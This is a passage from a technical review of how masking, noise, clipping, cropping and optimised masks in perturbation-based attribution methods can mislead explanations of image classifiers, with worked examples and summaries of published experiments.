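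*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes the noise separately for each image to keep the edited image as close as possible to the training distribution. Giving the noise the same average colour as its surroundings reduces the colour step at the border. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so noise drawn independently for each pixel still has much more fine texture than most of the content it replaces, even with the right mean and standard deviation.

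### One noise sample or many?

A method can draw the noise once and reuse it, or draw new noise for every run. One fixed sample makes the results reproducible, but any accidental pattern in it becomes part of the explanation.

Suppose LIME fills hidden segments with noise and the classifier is linear. If all the masks use the same noise image, a segment's coefficient is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − nᵢ) over its pixels. Each nᵢ deviates from the noise mean μ by the same amount for every mask, so adding masks doesn't reduce the resulting error. If each mask gets fresh noise, the errors average out as the number of masks grows, but the coefficients vary more when there are only a few masks.

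For a single region, averaging over n fresh noise samples divides the standard deviation by √n. In the four-pixel example, 100 samples reduce it from 0.77 to 0.08 and require 100 runs of the classifier. Averaging makes the measured drop more precise, but it doesn't remove the average response that the noise introduces, which stays at 0.28 for the edge filter however many samples the method uses. If a method optimises the mask against a fixed sample, the optimiser can also exploit the details of that sample.

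The stage at which a method averages over noise samples also matters, because the average of softmax outputs is not the softmax of the average logits. Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's logit is 6 above the second's with one noise sample and 2 below it with another. The first class then has probabilities of 0.998 and 0.12, which average 0.56. Averaging the logit differences instead gives 2, which softmax turns into 0.88. A method that reports an average probability should apply softmax before averaging. Averaging the noisy images before running the classifier would also change the result, because the noise would cancel and leave an almost flat patch, to which the edge filter barely responds.

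### Older experiments with uninformative noise

Image classifiers give definite answers to noise. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) added noise to photographs from 16 categories. At high noise levels, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labeled almost every image "bottle", while people spread their answers roughly evenly over the categories. The networks' preferred categories didn't match how common the categories were in the training data, so category frequency alone doesn't explain the preference.

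A network can become more certain as noise increases. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) found that with uniform noise, all the tested networks became more certain again at some of the higher noise levels and predicted only a few classes. Filling a region with weak noise can therefore introduce evidence for different classes than filling it with strong noise.

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) gave a convolutional network one million 28 × 28 pixel images of white noise and averaged the images that the network assigned to each handwritten digit. The averages resembled the digits, and the resemblance was already visible with 10,000 images. Used as templates, the averages classified 25.8% of real test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The network's answers therefore depended partly on chance similarities between the noise and the digits,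 which is how a fixed noise sample can favour a particular class.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network learns to ignore noise that appears in its training data. They placed a 10 × 10 patch of uniform noise in the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. In their quantitative test they used the same patch for all images, so it couldn't help distinguish the classes. The network reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, against 74.6% for a network trained on the unmodified images.

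The gradient of the class score was still clearly nonzero inside the patch. Kim, Seo and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features pass through the network because they produce positive values before a ReLU, which fits the edge filter example. They conclude that gradient maps can be "untruthful" because the maps highlight pixels irrelevant to the task.

The experiment shows that the network was sensitive to the patch, but not that it relied on the patch to choose a class. The gradient measures how the score would change if the patch changed slightly, but the patch never changed during training. Its contribution could therefore act as a constant, so training did little to push the weights on it to zero. Sensitivity is still enough to cause problems for explanations that use noise, because they replace ordinary pixels with values the network usually never encountered in training.

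### How do current models respond?

Recent models differ greatly in their response to the same noise, so a noise fill that is mild for one classifier can severely disturb another. Kim, Kawano and colleagues added noise to ImageNet photographs and tested 1,174 pretrained models. Among vision transformers with the same training recipe, patch size and 384-pixel input, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.5% for the smallest model and from 87.1% to 76.2% for the largest.

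A standard classifier must divide its probability among its classes, even if none fits. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can decline to choose one. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked several models from 2024 and early 2025 to put a very noisy photograph of a cat into one of ten categories. The smaller models gave answers such as "dog" and "automobile", while Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the categories applied. When the prompt allowed "unknown", all of the models chose it. Both of these studies add noise to the whole image, so they show how sensitive models are to noise but not how a noise-filled region affects the output when the rest of the image is intact.

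*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation, but for sound. The researchers edited spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time as a two-dimensional array. They tested three classifiers on 1,100 clips, using 9,600 partial masks and one fixed noise sample per clip. When noise replaced the whole spectrogram, one classifier's top answer was "White noise" for 969 clips. An image classifier without a noise class has to assign the same kind of evidence to objects.

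For the partial masks, García-Peguinho and colleagues drew a line in the space of all 527 logits from the fully filled spectrogram to the original. If restoring parts of the sound simply moved the output from one to the other, the outputs would lie on this line. Across the three classifiers and three fills, between 41% and 77% of the movement was perpendicular to it. They attribute this to the fill, but some of it could also come from the sound that remained, since a partly hidden clip may really resemble another class. In the classifier that most often answered "White noise", replacing less than a quarter of the spectrogram with noise raised the correct class's logit on average, which is harder to explain as lost content.

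## What happens when pixel values are clipped or a region is cut out?

Value clipping truncates pixel values to a permitted range, such as 0 to 1. Clipping a region means cutting it out along a hard boundary, or keeping only a rectangle of the image. Both can change a classifier's score for reasons unrelated to the content a method is meant to hide.

### Value clipping shifts the average of noise

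Programs clip noisy images because ordinary image formats have no values below black or above white. Suppose a method adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and σ = 0.2 to a black pixel. Half of the draws are negative, and clipping sets these to 0 and leaves the positive draws unchanged. The pixel is therefore exactly black half the time, and its average rises from 0 to σ/√(2π), or about 0.08. The arithmetic is the same as for the ReLU in the previous section.

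If a pixel's value is d, so that it lies d above black, clipping at 0 raises its average by

σφ(d/σ) − dΦ(−d/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(−d/σ) is the probability that the noise pushes the pixel below 0. Clipping at 1 lowers the average of bright pixels in the same way.

| Original value | Average after noise (σ = 0.2) and clipping | Share of draws at a limit |
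|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.08 | 50% at 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 31% at 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 16% at 0 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.50 | 0.6% at each end |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 31% at 1 |
| 1 (white) | 0.92 | 50% at 1 |

Clipping removes equal amounts of noise from both sides of the mid-grey pixel's value, so its average doesn't change. Darker pixels become brighter on average, and lighter pixels become darker. The average difference between black print and white paper falls from 1 to 0.84.

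For the four-pixel linear model from the previous section, adding zero-mean noise gave an expected drop of zero. Clipping raises the expected drop to 0.09. This is small compared with the standard deviation of a single draw, but averaging over many draws does not remove it.

Clipping causes a different problem when the fill is strong noise. If the noise has a mean of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, clipping sets about 16% of the values to exactly 0 and another 16% to 1. The average is still 0.5, but the region has a salt-and-pepper texture of black and white dots among the greys. If each colour channel gets its own noise, the dots are brightly coloured instead, and about 68% of pixels have at least one channel at 0 or 1. Clipping also reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.36, so a stated σ of 0.5 doesn't describe the noise that the classifier receives.

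### A case where clipping replaced the noise

Clipping does more damage when the pixel values are on the wrong scale. Preprocessing for most classifiers subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. Values below the average become negative, so clipping to the range 0 to 1 raises them all to the average.

In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained small recurrent networks with penalties on width, depth and processing time, and used attribution maps to see which parts of CIFAR-10 photographs the networks relied on. To make a map, they moved a 5 × 5 window across the 32 × 32 image one pixel at a time, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to the normalised values in the window and clipped the result to 0 to 1. Each window's value was the drop in the probability of the correct class, and each pixel's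 value was the average over the windows that contained it. They acknowledge in an appendix that the clipping has a larger effect than the noise and sets darker-than-average pixels to the mean colour, so the edit acts as a partial occlusion.

Three grey pixels show what happens, assuming a channel average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

| | Dark pixel | Medium pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
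| Original value | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Normalised value | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| After noise and clipping, typically | 0 | about 0.4 | 1 |
| Converted back to image units | 0.5 | about 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Change | +0.3 | about 0 | −0.15 |

The noise has little effect because its standard deviation is 0.0125 in image units, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The dark pixel would need a noise value 24 standard deviations above zero to rise above the lower limit. Clipping also changes bright pixels, since with these figures it limits every value in the window to between 0.5 and 0.75.

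The map depends heavily on brightness. If the score is equally sensitive to all three pixels, the dark one changes it twice as much as the bright one, and the medium one barely changes it. A dog in medium tones on dark ground would barely change when the window covered it, while the ground would turn grey. The map could then highlight the ground even if the network relied on the dog. An ordinary mean-colour fill also changes some pixels more than others, but it would still change the medium pixel by 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the bright one.

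Clipping also changes colours, because each channel has its own limits. With the same average and standard deviation for all channels, a blue pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 becomes a much greyer blue, with values of roughly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75.

Butkus and colleagues compared networks using the maps and found that heavily depth-constrained ones relied on evidence spread more widely across the image. Every network received the same edits, so brightness alone doesn't explain the difference, although the networks could differ in how strongly they react to brightness changes. At matched accuracy, the researchers report only a small trend, and they leave a more controlled investigation for future work.

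### The right order of operations

The safe order is to add noise to the image in its original units, clip to the range 0 to 1, and then normalise. If only normalised values are available, a program can clip each channel to (0 − average)/(standard deviation) and (1 − average)/(standard deviation), which are −2 and 2 in the example. The noise level must also be divided by the standard deviation, so σ = 0.05 in image units becomes 0.2 after normalisation.

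When the steps are done in the correct order, noise with σ = 0.05 in image units leaves the averages of all three pixels almost unchanged. But such faint noise leaves the content visible, so the map would measure sensitivity to a light speckle. The maps of Butkus and colleagues resemble occlusion maps only because of the clipping. A program can hide a region with the mean colour by setting its normalised values to zero directly. Butkus and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on processing time, where a grey square over 20% of the image lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 67.7%.

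### Hard edges

A cut-out creates a boundary between the photograph and the fill, and an edge filter responds strongly along it, as in the Sobel example. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) hid a central square in a photograph of a dog by setting the values there to zero at every layer of a ResNet-50. After the first residual block, an early stage of the network, they found unusually high values along the square's top edge. They attribute these to the sudden step to zero, which triggers filters sensitive to edges. When they extended the visible values a short way into the hidden area, the high values along the edge disappeared. This is only one image, but the result is consistent with the Sobel example.

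They also compared ways of hiding increasing fractions of each ImageNet photograph. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction hidden, so a higher number means the network kept more of its accuracy. Layer masking, their own technique, applies the mask inside the network's layers so that the fill and the mask's shape have little influence.

| What hides the 16 × 16 patches | Random patches first | Most important patches first |
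|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Hiding random parts of the image with black or grey patches hurt the network more than hiding the most important parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered patches look like a maze or a crossword, while the important patches usually adjoin and form one shape. Layer masking restored the expected order, as did using irregular segments instead of squares. With grey fill, the areas were 0.463 for random segments and 0.137 for the most important ones.

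Scattering also creates much more border. Forty-nine separate patches covering a quarter of a 224 × 224 image have 3,136 pixels of border, seven times as much as a single square of the same area. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra border from that of the grid pattern, but both come from the mask, and methods that hide random squares produce both.

### The outline of a removed object

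A mask that follows an object exactly still shows the object's outline. A patch in the shape of sunglasses on a face still looks like sunglasses, whatever its colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this with photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They hid the labelled object, then cut its mask into four pieces of 112 × 112 pixels and moved each to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour but no longer has the object's outline.

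Breaking the mask also uncovers parts of the object, which should itself raise accuracy. The gap in accuracy between the two masks therefore can't measure the outline's effect for any single fill, but it can be compared across fills. On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object hidden and the highest with the broken mask. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey fill than with layer masking, which suggests that the filled shape was still helping the network. Colour also contributed, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher with the object hidden behind its own outline than with the broken mask.

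In these cases the outline adds evidence for the correct class, so the recorded drop is too small. The outline can also add evidence for another class. With black fill, the network often classified prairie grouse as black grouse, and bee-eaters as kites or vultures. A drop in the score for "prairie grouse" then includes the effect of painting a black bird into the picture. Training with grey patches made a second ResNet-50 much more tolerant of grey areas, but that network still seemed to use the mask's shape for sunglasses and megaliths.

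A mask's position alone can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If a test hides the object and then retrains the classifier on the edited images, the new classifier can infer the answer from the location of the hidden pixels. The paper calls this class information leakage and proposes fills that make it harder to infer the mask from the edited image.

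*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compared mask shapes. PixelSHAP hides whole objects and measures how much a vision-language model's answer changes. Each test photograph came with a question about one object, which GPT-4o had chosen in advance. The table shows how often PixelSHAP ranked that object first.

| Model | Exact outline | Rectangle | Rectangle that spares neighbouring objects |
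|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

The third mask did best for all four models. Goldshmidt attributes its advantage over the exact outline to the silhouette an exact outline leaves, from which a model can recognise the hidden object. This is plausible, but a rectangle also hides more of the image, and the experiment doesn't control for area. The plain rectangle did worse than the exact outline for three of the models, so covering neighbouring objects can do more harm than leaving a silhouette.

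There is also evidence that these models get fairly little information from a silhouette alone. *BareBones* (2026) reduces photographs to white shapes on black, without texture or surroundings, and finds that all the vision-language models it tests recognise far less in the shapes than in the originals. However, an explanation method normally leaves the surroundings in place, and a sunglasses-shaped patch is easier to interpret on a face than on a black background.

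A mask that follows an object's outline exactly can also leave traces of the object around its edge. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) masked a group of rose hips and filled the gap with LaMa, an inpainting network. LaMa painted the rose hips back in from these traces. When the mask was extended by a few pixels, LaMa painted background instead. A classifier can receive the same traces, so they may still give it evidence of the hidden object.

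### Content pasted in from another image

A method can avoid flat colours and noise by pasting in a piece of another photograph, as the less computationally intensive version of prediction difference analysis does. The pasted piece looks natural in isolation, but it also gives the classifier new evidence. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, measured this effect by cutting animals and vehicles out of photographs and placing them on eight kinds of background. The objects kept the same size and position, and every background crop appeared with every kind of object. Forty ImageNet classifiers chose among the eight object labels.

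The reference was accuracy on the same object against flat grey. For the 20 classifiers in the first half of the study, putting airplanes on clouds lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, and putting them on buildings lowered it by 51. Accuracy on trucks fell by less than 1 point against sky and by 21 against sea, while accuracy on dogs never fell by more than about 2. Natural content was therefore often much less neutral than grey, and its effect depended on both the object and the background.

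To separate the effect of the content from that of pasting, Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph, after one extra crop and resize of the surroundings. For 18 of the 20 classifiers in the second half, the number of correct answers changed by at most 8 out of 800 on the first set of photographs, and for 14 it did so on a new set. Those 14 had an accuracy of 43.7% on the combination of objects and backgrounds that was hardest for the first half, compared with 50.3% on random combinations. Pasting alone can't easily explain this gap, because both conditions involved the same pasting.

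The control has limits because gains and losses on individual images can cancel in the total, and because an object returned to its own photograph matches its surroundings in light and colour, whereas content from another photograph often doesn't. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists the usual mismatches as light direction, shadows, colour tone and possibly scale or perspective, but doesn't measure their separate effects. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that external backgrounds, black masks and random noise can distort an image's meaning, but their experiments test a training method and don't isolate this effect.

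### Cropping and resizing

Cropping removes the need for a fill, but Dabkowski and Gal still list it among the operations that introduce new evidence. They use crops in their measure of map quality because a crop can't contain an adversarial pattern made by the mask. But cropping changes the object's size, its surroundings, and often its proportions.

If a method cuts out a region 112 pixels wide and 56 high and stretches it to 224 × 224, the width doubles and the height quadruples, so a round wheel becomes an oval twice as tall as it is wide. Stretching also makes gradual changes in brightness gentler. If brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel from left to right, the Sobel filter gives 0.8 before the resize and 0.4 after it. A texture may therefore match a different filter after the resize.

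*Beyond Resolution* (2026) tests how an object's share of the image affects a model's features when the object's resolution stays fixed. It places the same crop, 256 pixels on its longest side, at the centre of grey canvases from 256 to 1,536 pixels wide. The vision model DINOv3-L processes each canvas at its original size, so the object's pixels never change. The cosine similarity between the model's features for the object on different canvases falls as low as 0.77, where 1 would mean that the features pointed in the same direction. Larger canvases also contain more grey, so part of the change may come from the fill. The result is still relevant to preservation masks, which often leave a small object in a large flat area.

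Losing context changes a model's internal representation even of pixels that stay the same. *ResVision* (2026) compares the same small patch in a complete image and in progressively narrower crops, using 50 images. The first processing step gives identical results because it uses only the patch. After later steps combine the patch with its surroundings, the similarity falls to 0.389 for a crop one eighth as wide as the image, and to 0.305 when the model also counts positions from the crop's corner. These figures compare features, not class scores, but a classifier computes its scores from such features.

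Cropping can shift image features systematically. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) measures the average features of each class in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Tighter crops make the features of images in a class more alike but move their average further from the whole-image average. Cropping can also remove context that helps identify the class. *Corner Cases* (2025) removes objects from ImageNet photographs with LaMa, widening each mask first to avoid edge effects, and finds that the backgrounds still contain cues to the images' labels.

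Changing an object's size or orientation can also make a model miss it. *ContextShift* (2026) manipulates objects in photographs and tests object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them. The main effect is that the detectors miss more objects, while false detections stay relatively stable. Rotation has the strongest effect, reducing predictions per image by 30.2%, even though it preserves the object's size and location. Stretching a crop also gives the object an unfamiliar appearance, although it doesn't rotate the object.

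*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) separates several of these effects by changing one property of the image at a time, using vision-language models that give numerical estimates. One version of each image shows only the target object on grey, and another adds a 50-pixel ring of its surroundings, so the difference between a model's estimates reflects local context. A third shows a random rectangle with the same area as the object. This controls for the number of visible pixels but not for the outline, because the rectangle replaces the object's silhouette with four straight edges. To test the effect of size, the researchers scale the object-only image by factors of 1.4 and 0.6. If a model's estimate is proportional to the object's width in the image, the two estimates should differ by a factor of about 2.33. If scale doesn't affect the model, they should be the same.

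## How misleading can an optimised mask become?

The shape of an occlusion square or a LIME segment is fixed before the method measures any change in score. A method that optimises a mask adjusts hundreds or thousands of values to change the score as much as possible, so it can unintentionally create an artifact. In the worst case, the edited photograph looks unchanged, but the classifier no longer recognises the object, and the attribution map is a faint speckle unrelated to it.

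### The deletion objective and its worst case

Fong and Vedaldi look for the smallest deletion that destroys a prediction by minimising

λ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + f(E)

For preservation, the objective to minimise is λ Σ mᵢ − f(E), where mᵢ is the mask's value at pixel i, f(E) is the softmax probability of the target class for the edited image, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises area, adding λ for a fully replaced pixel and λ/2 for a half-replaced one. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the objective responds to a small change in each mask value and moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

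A linear approximation shows where this can lead. For small edits, the logit of the target class falls by about

Σ gᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

where gᵢ is the pixel's contribution: the slope of the logit with respect to the pixel, times the difference between the pixel and the fill. Suppose a 224 × 224 image has one mask value per pixel, or 50,176 in total, and each contribution is 0.01 or −0.01 at random. About half the pixels are then helpful to the class, so dimming them (moving them towards a black fill) lowers the logit.

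| Mask | Change in the logit | Area penalty, in fully deleted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Dim only the helpful pixels by 2% | Falls by about 5 | 502 |
| Dim every pixel by 2% | Typically 0.045, up or down | 1,004 |
| Delete an arbitrary 1% of the image | Typically 0.22, up or down | 502 |

The selective mask's tiny effects all have the same sign, so they add up to 25,088 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 5. The effects of a mask that dims every pixel mostly cancel. The selective mask has the same area penalty as a mask that deletes 1% of the image, but it doesn't delete any pixels.

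If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the class's logit reduces its probability from 0.9 to about 0.06. With λ = 0.0001, the value Fong and Vedaldi use, the area penalty is 0.05, so the objective falls from 0.9 to about 0.11. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with a brightness of 200 would change to 196, which is too small a change to notice.

Gradient descent finds this pattern easily because the gradient at the unedited image already shows which pixels support the class. The first steps dim all of these pixels slightly, and the class probability can collapse before any region has disappeared. Deleting a real object would then barely lower the probability further.

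These figures are only illustrative, because in real networks contributions vary in size and neighbouring pixels often contribute in the same direction. But *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) discusses how the effect of some tiny edits can grow exponentially with the number of layers in a deep network. A real network can therefore be more vulnerable than the linear example suggests.

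### The 2017 demonstrations

Fong and Vedaldi show two misleading masks for photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly and confidently. In the first, the search lowered the scores of the top five predicted classes using constant, noise and blurred fills together, and the resulting mask had structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In the second, the search used a constant fill and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole.

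Both searches already penalised rough masks, and the second used the same penalty weights as the paper's final method. The cup also shows that combining several fills isn't enough to prevent artifacts.

Dabkowski and Gal give an example closer to the linear worst case. They apply an adversarial mask to a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". The photograph looks almost unchanged to a person, but the classifier no longer recognises a tabby cat. These examples were selected, so they show that such masks exist but not how often an unprotected search produces them.

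### The objectives with their defences

Fong and Vedaldi's full objective is

λ₁ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ Σ |∇mᵢ|^β + average of f(E) over random shifts

where ∇mᵢ measures how much the mask changes between neighbouring pixels. This middle term is a total-variation penalty, which discourages rough masks.

Dabkowski and Gal minimise

λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f(E) + λ₃ f(E′)^λ₄

TV(M) is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV(M) is the mask's average. E keeps the selected region and E′ removes it, so the same mask has to work for both preservation and deletion.

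| | Fong and Vedaldi | Dabkowski and Gal |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 28 × 28, enlarged 8 times, then blurred with σ = 5 | A quarter of the image's resolution, enlarged 4 times |
| Weight on area | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Weight on roughness | 0.01, with β = 3 | 10 |
| Other weights | None | λ₃ = 5, λ₄ = 0.3 |
| Fill | Blur with σ = 10 | Half the time blur with σ = 10, otherwise a random colour plus Gaussian noise |
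| Random shifts | 0 to 3 pixels | None |
| Search | 300 steps per image, learning rate 0.1 | One network trained for each classifier |

Dabkowski and Gal's first two weights appear to have been swapped in print, as they would make sense the other way round. With the printed area weight of 0.001, a mask that keeps the entire image adds only 0.001 to the objective. Such a mask also has no roughness, so the objective would give almost no advantage to a smaller region.

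### What each defence blocks

The total-variation penalty mainly penalises patterns with strong contrast. In the selective mask, about half of the 100,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels differ by 0.02. Fong and Vedaldi's penalty cubes these differences, so the whole near-invisible speckle adds 0.004 to the objective. A square hole of 22 × 22 pixels, about 1% of the image, adds 0.88 because of its sharp outline, which is about 220 times more. If the exponent β were 1 instead of 3, the speckle would add 10 and the hole would still add 0.88.

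The low-resolution mask is much more effective against the speckle. Each of its 784 values controls a block of 8 × 8 pixels, where the 64 random contributions mostly cancel and leave about 0.064 on average. Dimming the helpful half of the blocks by 2% lowers the logit by 392 × 0.064 × 0.02, or about 0.5 instead of 5. A fall of 5 would need 20% dimming, with ten times the area penalty and a visible change to the image. The low-resolution mask can still remove a real object effectively because the object's pixels tend to contribute in the same direction. If all 64 pixels in a block are helpful, their contributions add up to 0.64.

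Random jitter shifts the image relative to the mask at each step, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment stops working. If the shifts of 0 to 3 pixels apply both horizontally and vertically, there are 16 possible alignments. The search can then use only the part of the pattern that helps on average across all 16. In the example with one mask value per pixel, this reduces the effect from about 5 to about 1. Jitter protects the 28 × 28 mask less because its blocks are wider than the shifts.

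A blurred fill leaves an optimised mask little scope to draw new shapes. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 0.8. With a constant fill of 0.45, a sharp mask can draw marks in an empty sky with a contrast of 0.35. With a blurred fill, the sky's brightness barely changes, so the marks would have almost no contrast. But blur can also leave evidence in place, which Dabkowski and Gal note for seashores and mountains, where much of the information is in broad shapes.

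Drawing a fresh fill each time prevents the search from relying on one colour or noise pattern. A grey pixel gets darker when blended with a black fill and brighter with a white one, so the same mask value can have opposite effects. But a random fill has the same average effect on a linear score as its mean colour. A mask pattern that works with a fill of that colour therefore still works on average with random fills, so fresh fills are only a partial defence.

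A masking network can't fit a separate pattern to each image, and Dabkowski and Gal argue that it acts as a regulariser because it can produce some patterns more easily than others. They acknowledge that it could still learn to make adversarial masks. They also report that random fills greatly improved the masks during training, which suggests that using a network wasn't enough protection on its own.

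Neither paper tests every defence separately, but both check the finished masks. Fong and Vedaldi apply simplified masks with different fills, and Dabkowski and Gal use cropping. Fong and Vedaldi also computed masks for 5,000 adversarial images and applied them. The classifier then ranked its label for the clean image first 40.64% of the time. A coarse, blurred edit can therefore disrupt a fine adversarial pattern, but it often doesn't restore the original prediction.

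### Does noise make artifacts easier or harder to build?

The two papers seem to disagree about noise. Fong and Vedaldi find that noise and constant fills create artifacts more easily than blur because these fills allow sharp colour contrasts. Dabkowski and Gal say that a random colour with added noise makes it slightly harder to produce reliable artifacts.

The remarks are compatible because Fong and Vedaldi compare noise with blur, while Dabkowski and Gal compare a random, noisy fill with a fixed value of zero. Dabkowski and Gal also say that blur makes fine artifacts "much harder" to generate. Together, the papers suggest that blur is the safest of these fills, a fixed constant is the least safe, and a fresh random colour with noise is between them.

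The noise has to be fresh, because a search can exploit the details of a fixed sample.

### Preservation and overinterpretation

A preservation search can find a few pixels that the classifier classifies as an object even though people see nothing there. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in a region without any meaningful features.

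On CIFAR-10, the pixel that mattered least to the classifier's confidence was repeatedly replaced with the mean colour until 5% of the image remained, about 51 of 1,024 pixels. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on full images.

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

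The networks were slightly more confident on the selected fragments than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify fragments of 100 images averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with a reported accuracy of roughly 94% for people on complete images.

Carter and colleagues distinguish these fragments from adversarial examples because the remaining pixels are unmodified, but the other 95% of the image is fill. There are also more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, and the procedure queries the network throughout its search. The fragments were often specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, a ResNet20 and a VGG16 achieved only 25.8% to 29.2% on them.

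Carter and colleagues checked whether the fragments contain real statistical patterns by training new networks on fragments of the training images and testing them on fragments of the test images. Accuracy was 92.5% for ResNet20, 95.0% for ResNet18 and 92.6% for VGG16, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. They conclude that the fragments contain valid signals that generalise to new images.

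This conclusion is too strong, because the pixels in both the training and the test images were selected using the first network, to support its prediction. Their arrangement could therefore encode that prediction, and a new network could learn to decode it, which is a form of the class information leakage described in the previous section. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid revealing the true class of misclassified images, but the selection could still reveal the first network's prediction, which was correct more than 92% of the time.

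On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of only 9.1% of an image's pixels to be at least 90% confident. For a pizza, these pixels were concentrated on the plate's outline and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. The network could have learned from real photographs to associate a round plate with pizza. The connection between scattered sky pixels and a traffic light is less obvious, so the mask may have contributed more to the network's confidence in that case.

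Averaging the outputs of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident prediction. Input dropout, which randomly sets 20% of the pixels to zero during training and testing, had the same effect. For ResNet20, dropout lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on corrupted ones from 69.4% to 75.5%. However, both methods produce a different classifier, so they don't help explain an existing one.

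### Extremal perturbations

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) replaces the penalties on area and roughness with constraints. The method fixes the fraction of the image that the mask may preserve and searches for the mask of that size with the highest score. It repeats this for several sizes and reports the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score, usually the score of the original image. A version for deletion works similarly.

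To enforce the size, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with the sorted values of an ideal mask, which contains only zeros and ones. The penalty is the sum of squared differences. A true 1% deletion has a penalty of zero, whereas the selective mask from the linear example has a penalty of about 492, which the method multiplies by at least 300. Replacing deletion with faint dimming therefore no longer keeps the penalty low.

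The second constraint is smoothness. Fong and colleagues place a smooth disc around each point, scale it by the mask's value there, and take the largest value where discs overlap. The mask then cannot change more sharply than the edge of a disc, but a value of 1 stays at 1, whereas ordinary blurring would turn an isolated 1 into a weak bump. In practice, they use a softened maximum, which is easier to optimise. The fill is a blurred copy of the image, which also limits sharp contrasts.

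They optimised each mask for 1,600 steps. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks gave higher scores, up to the size at which the score matched the original image's. They take this as a sign that networks usually accumulate evidence steadily. The result is weak evidence against artifacts, since a larger mask also gives the optimisation more freedom to raise the score. For a photograph of a porcupine, preserving about 15% of the image scored higher than preserving all of it. The mask may have removed evidence for other classes, but the blur or the mask's shape could also have raised the score.

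They also tested whether the highest point of the attribution map fell on the right object. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the method was right 88.0% of the time for VGG16, compared with 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. For ResNet50, it scored 88.9% and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%. These results suggest that the masks usually locate the right object, but they don't show that the classifier relied on exactly the pixels the masks select.

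### Defences inside the network

Smooth masks can't show fine detail, so some methods try to block artifacts without smoothing the mask. FGVis, from Wagner and colleagues' *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), filters the gradients during the search. According to *HyenaPixel* (2024), it blocks those that would push an activation layer's output beyond an upper or lower bound. This makes it harder for an edit to lower the target score by producing extreme activations inside the network.

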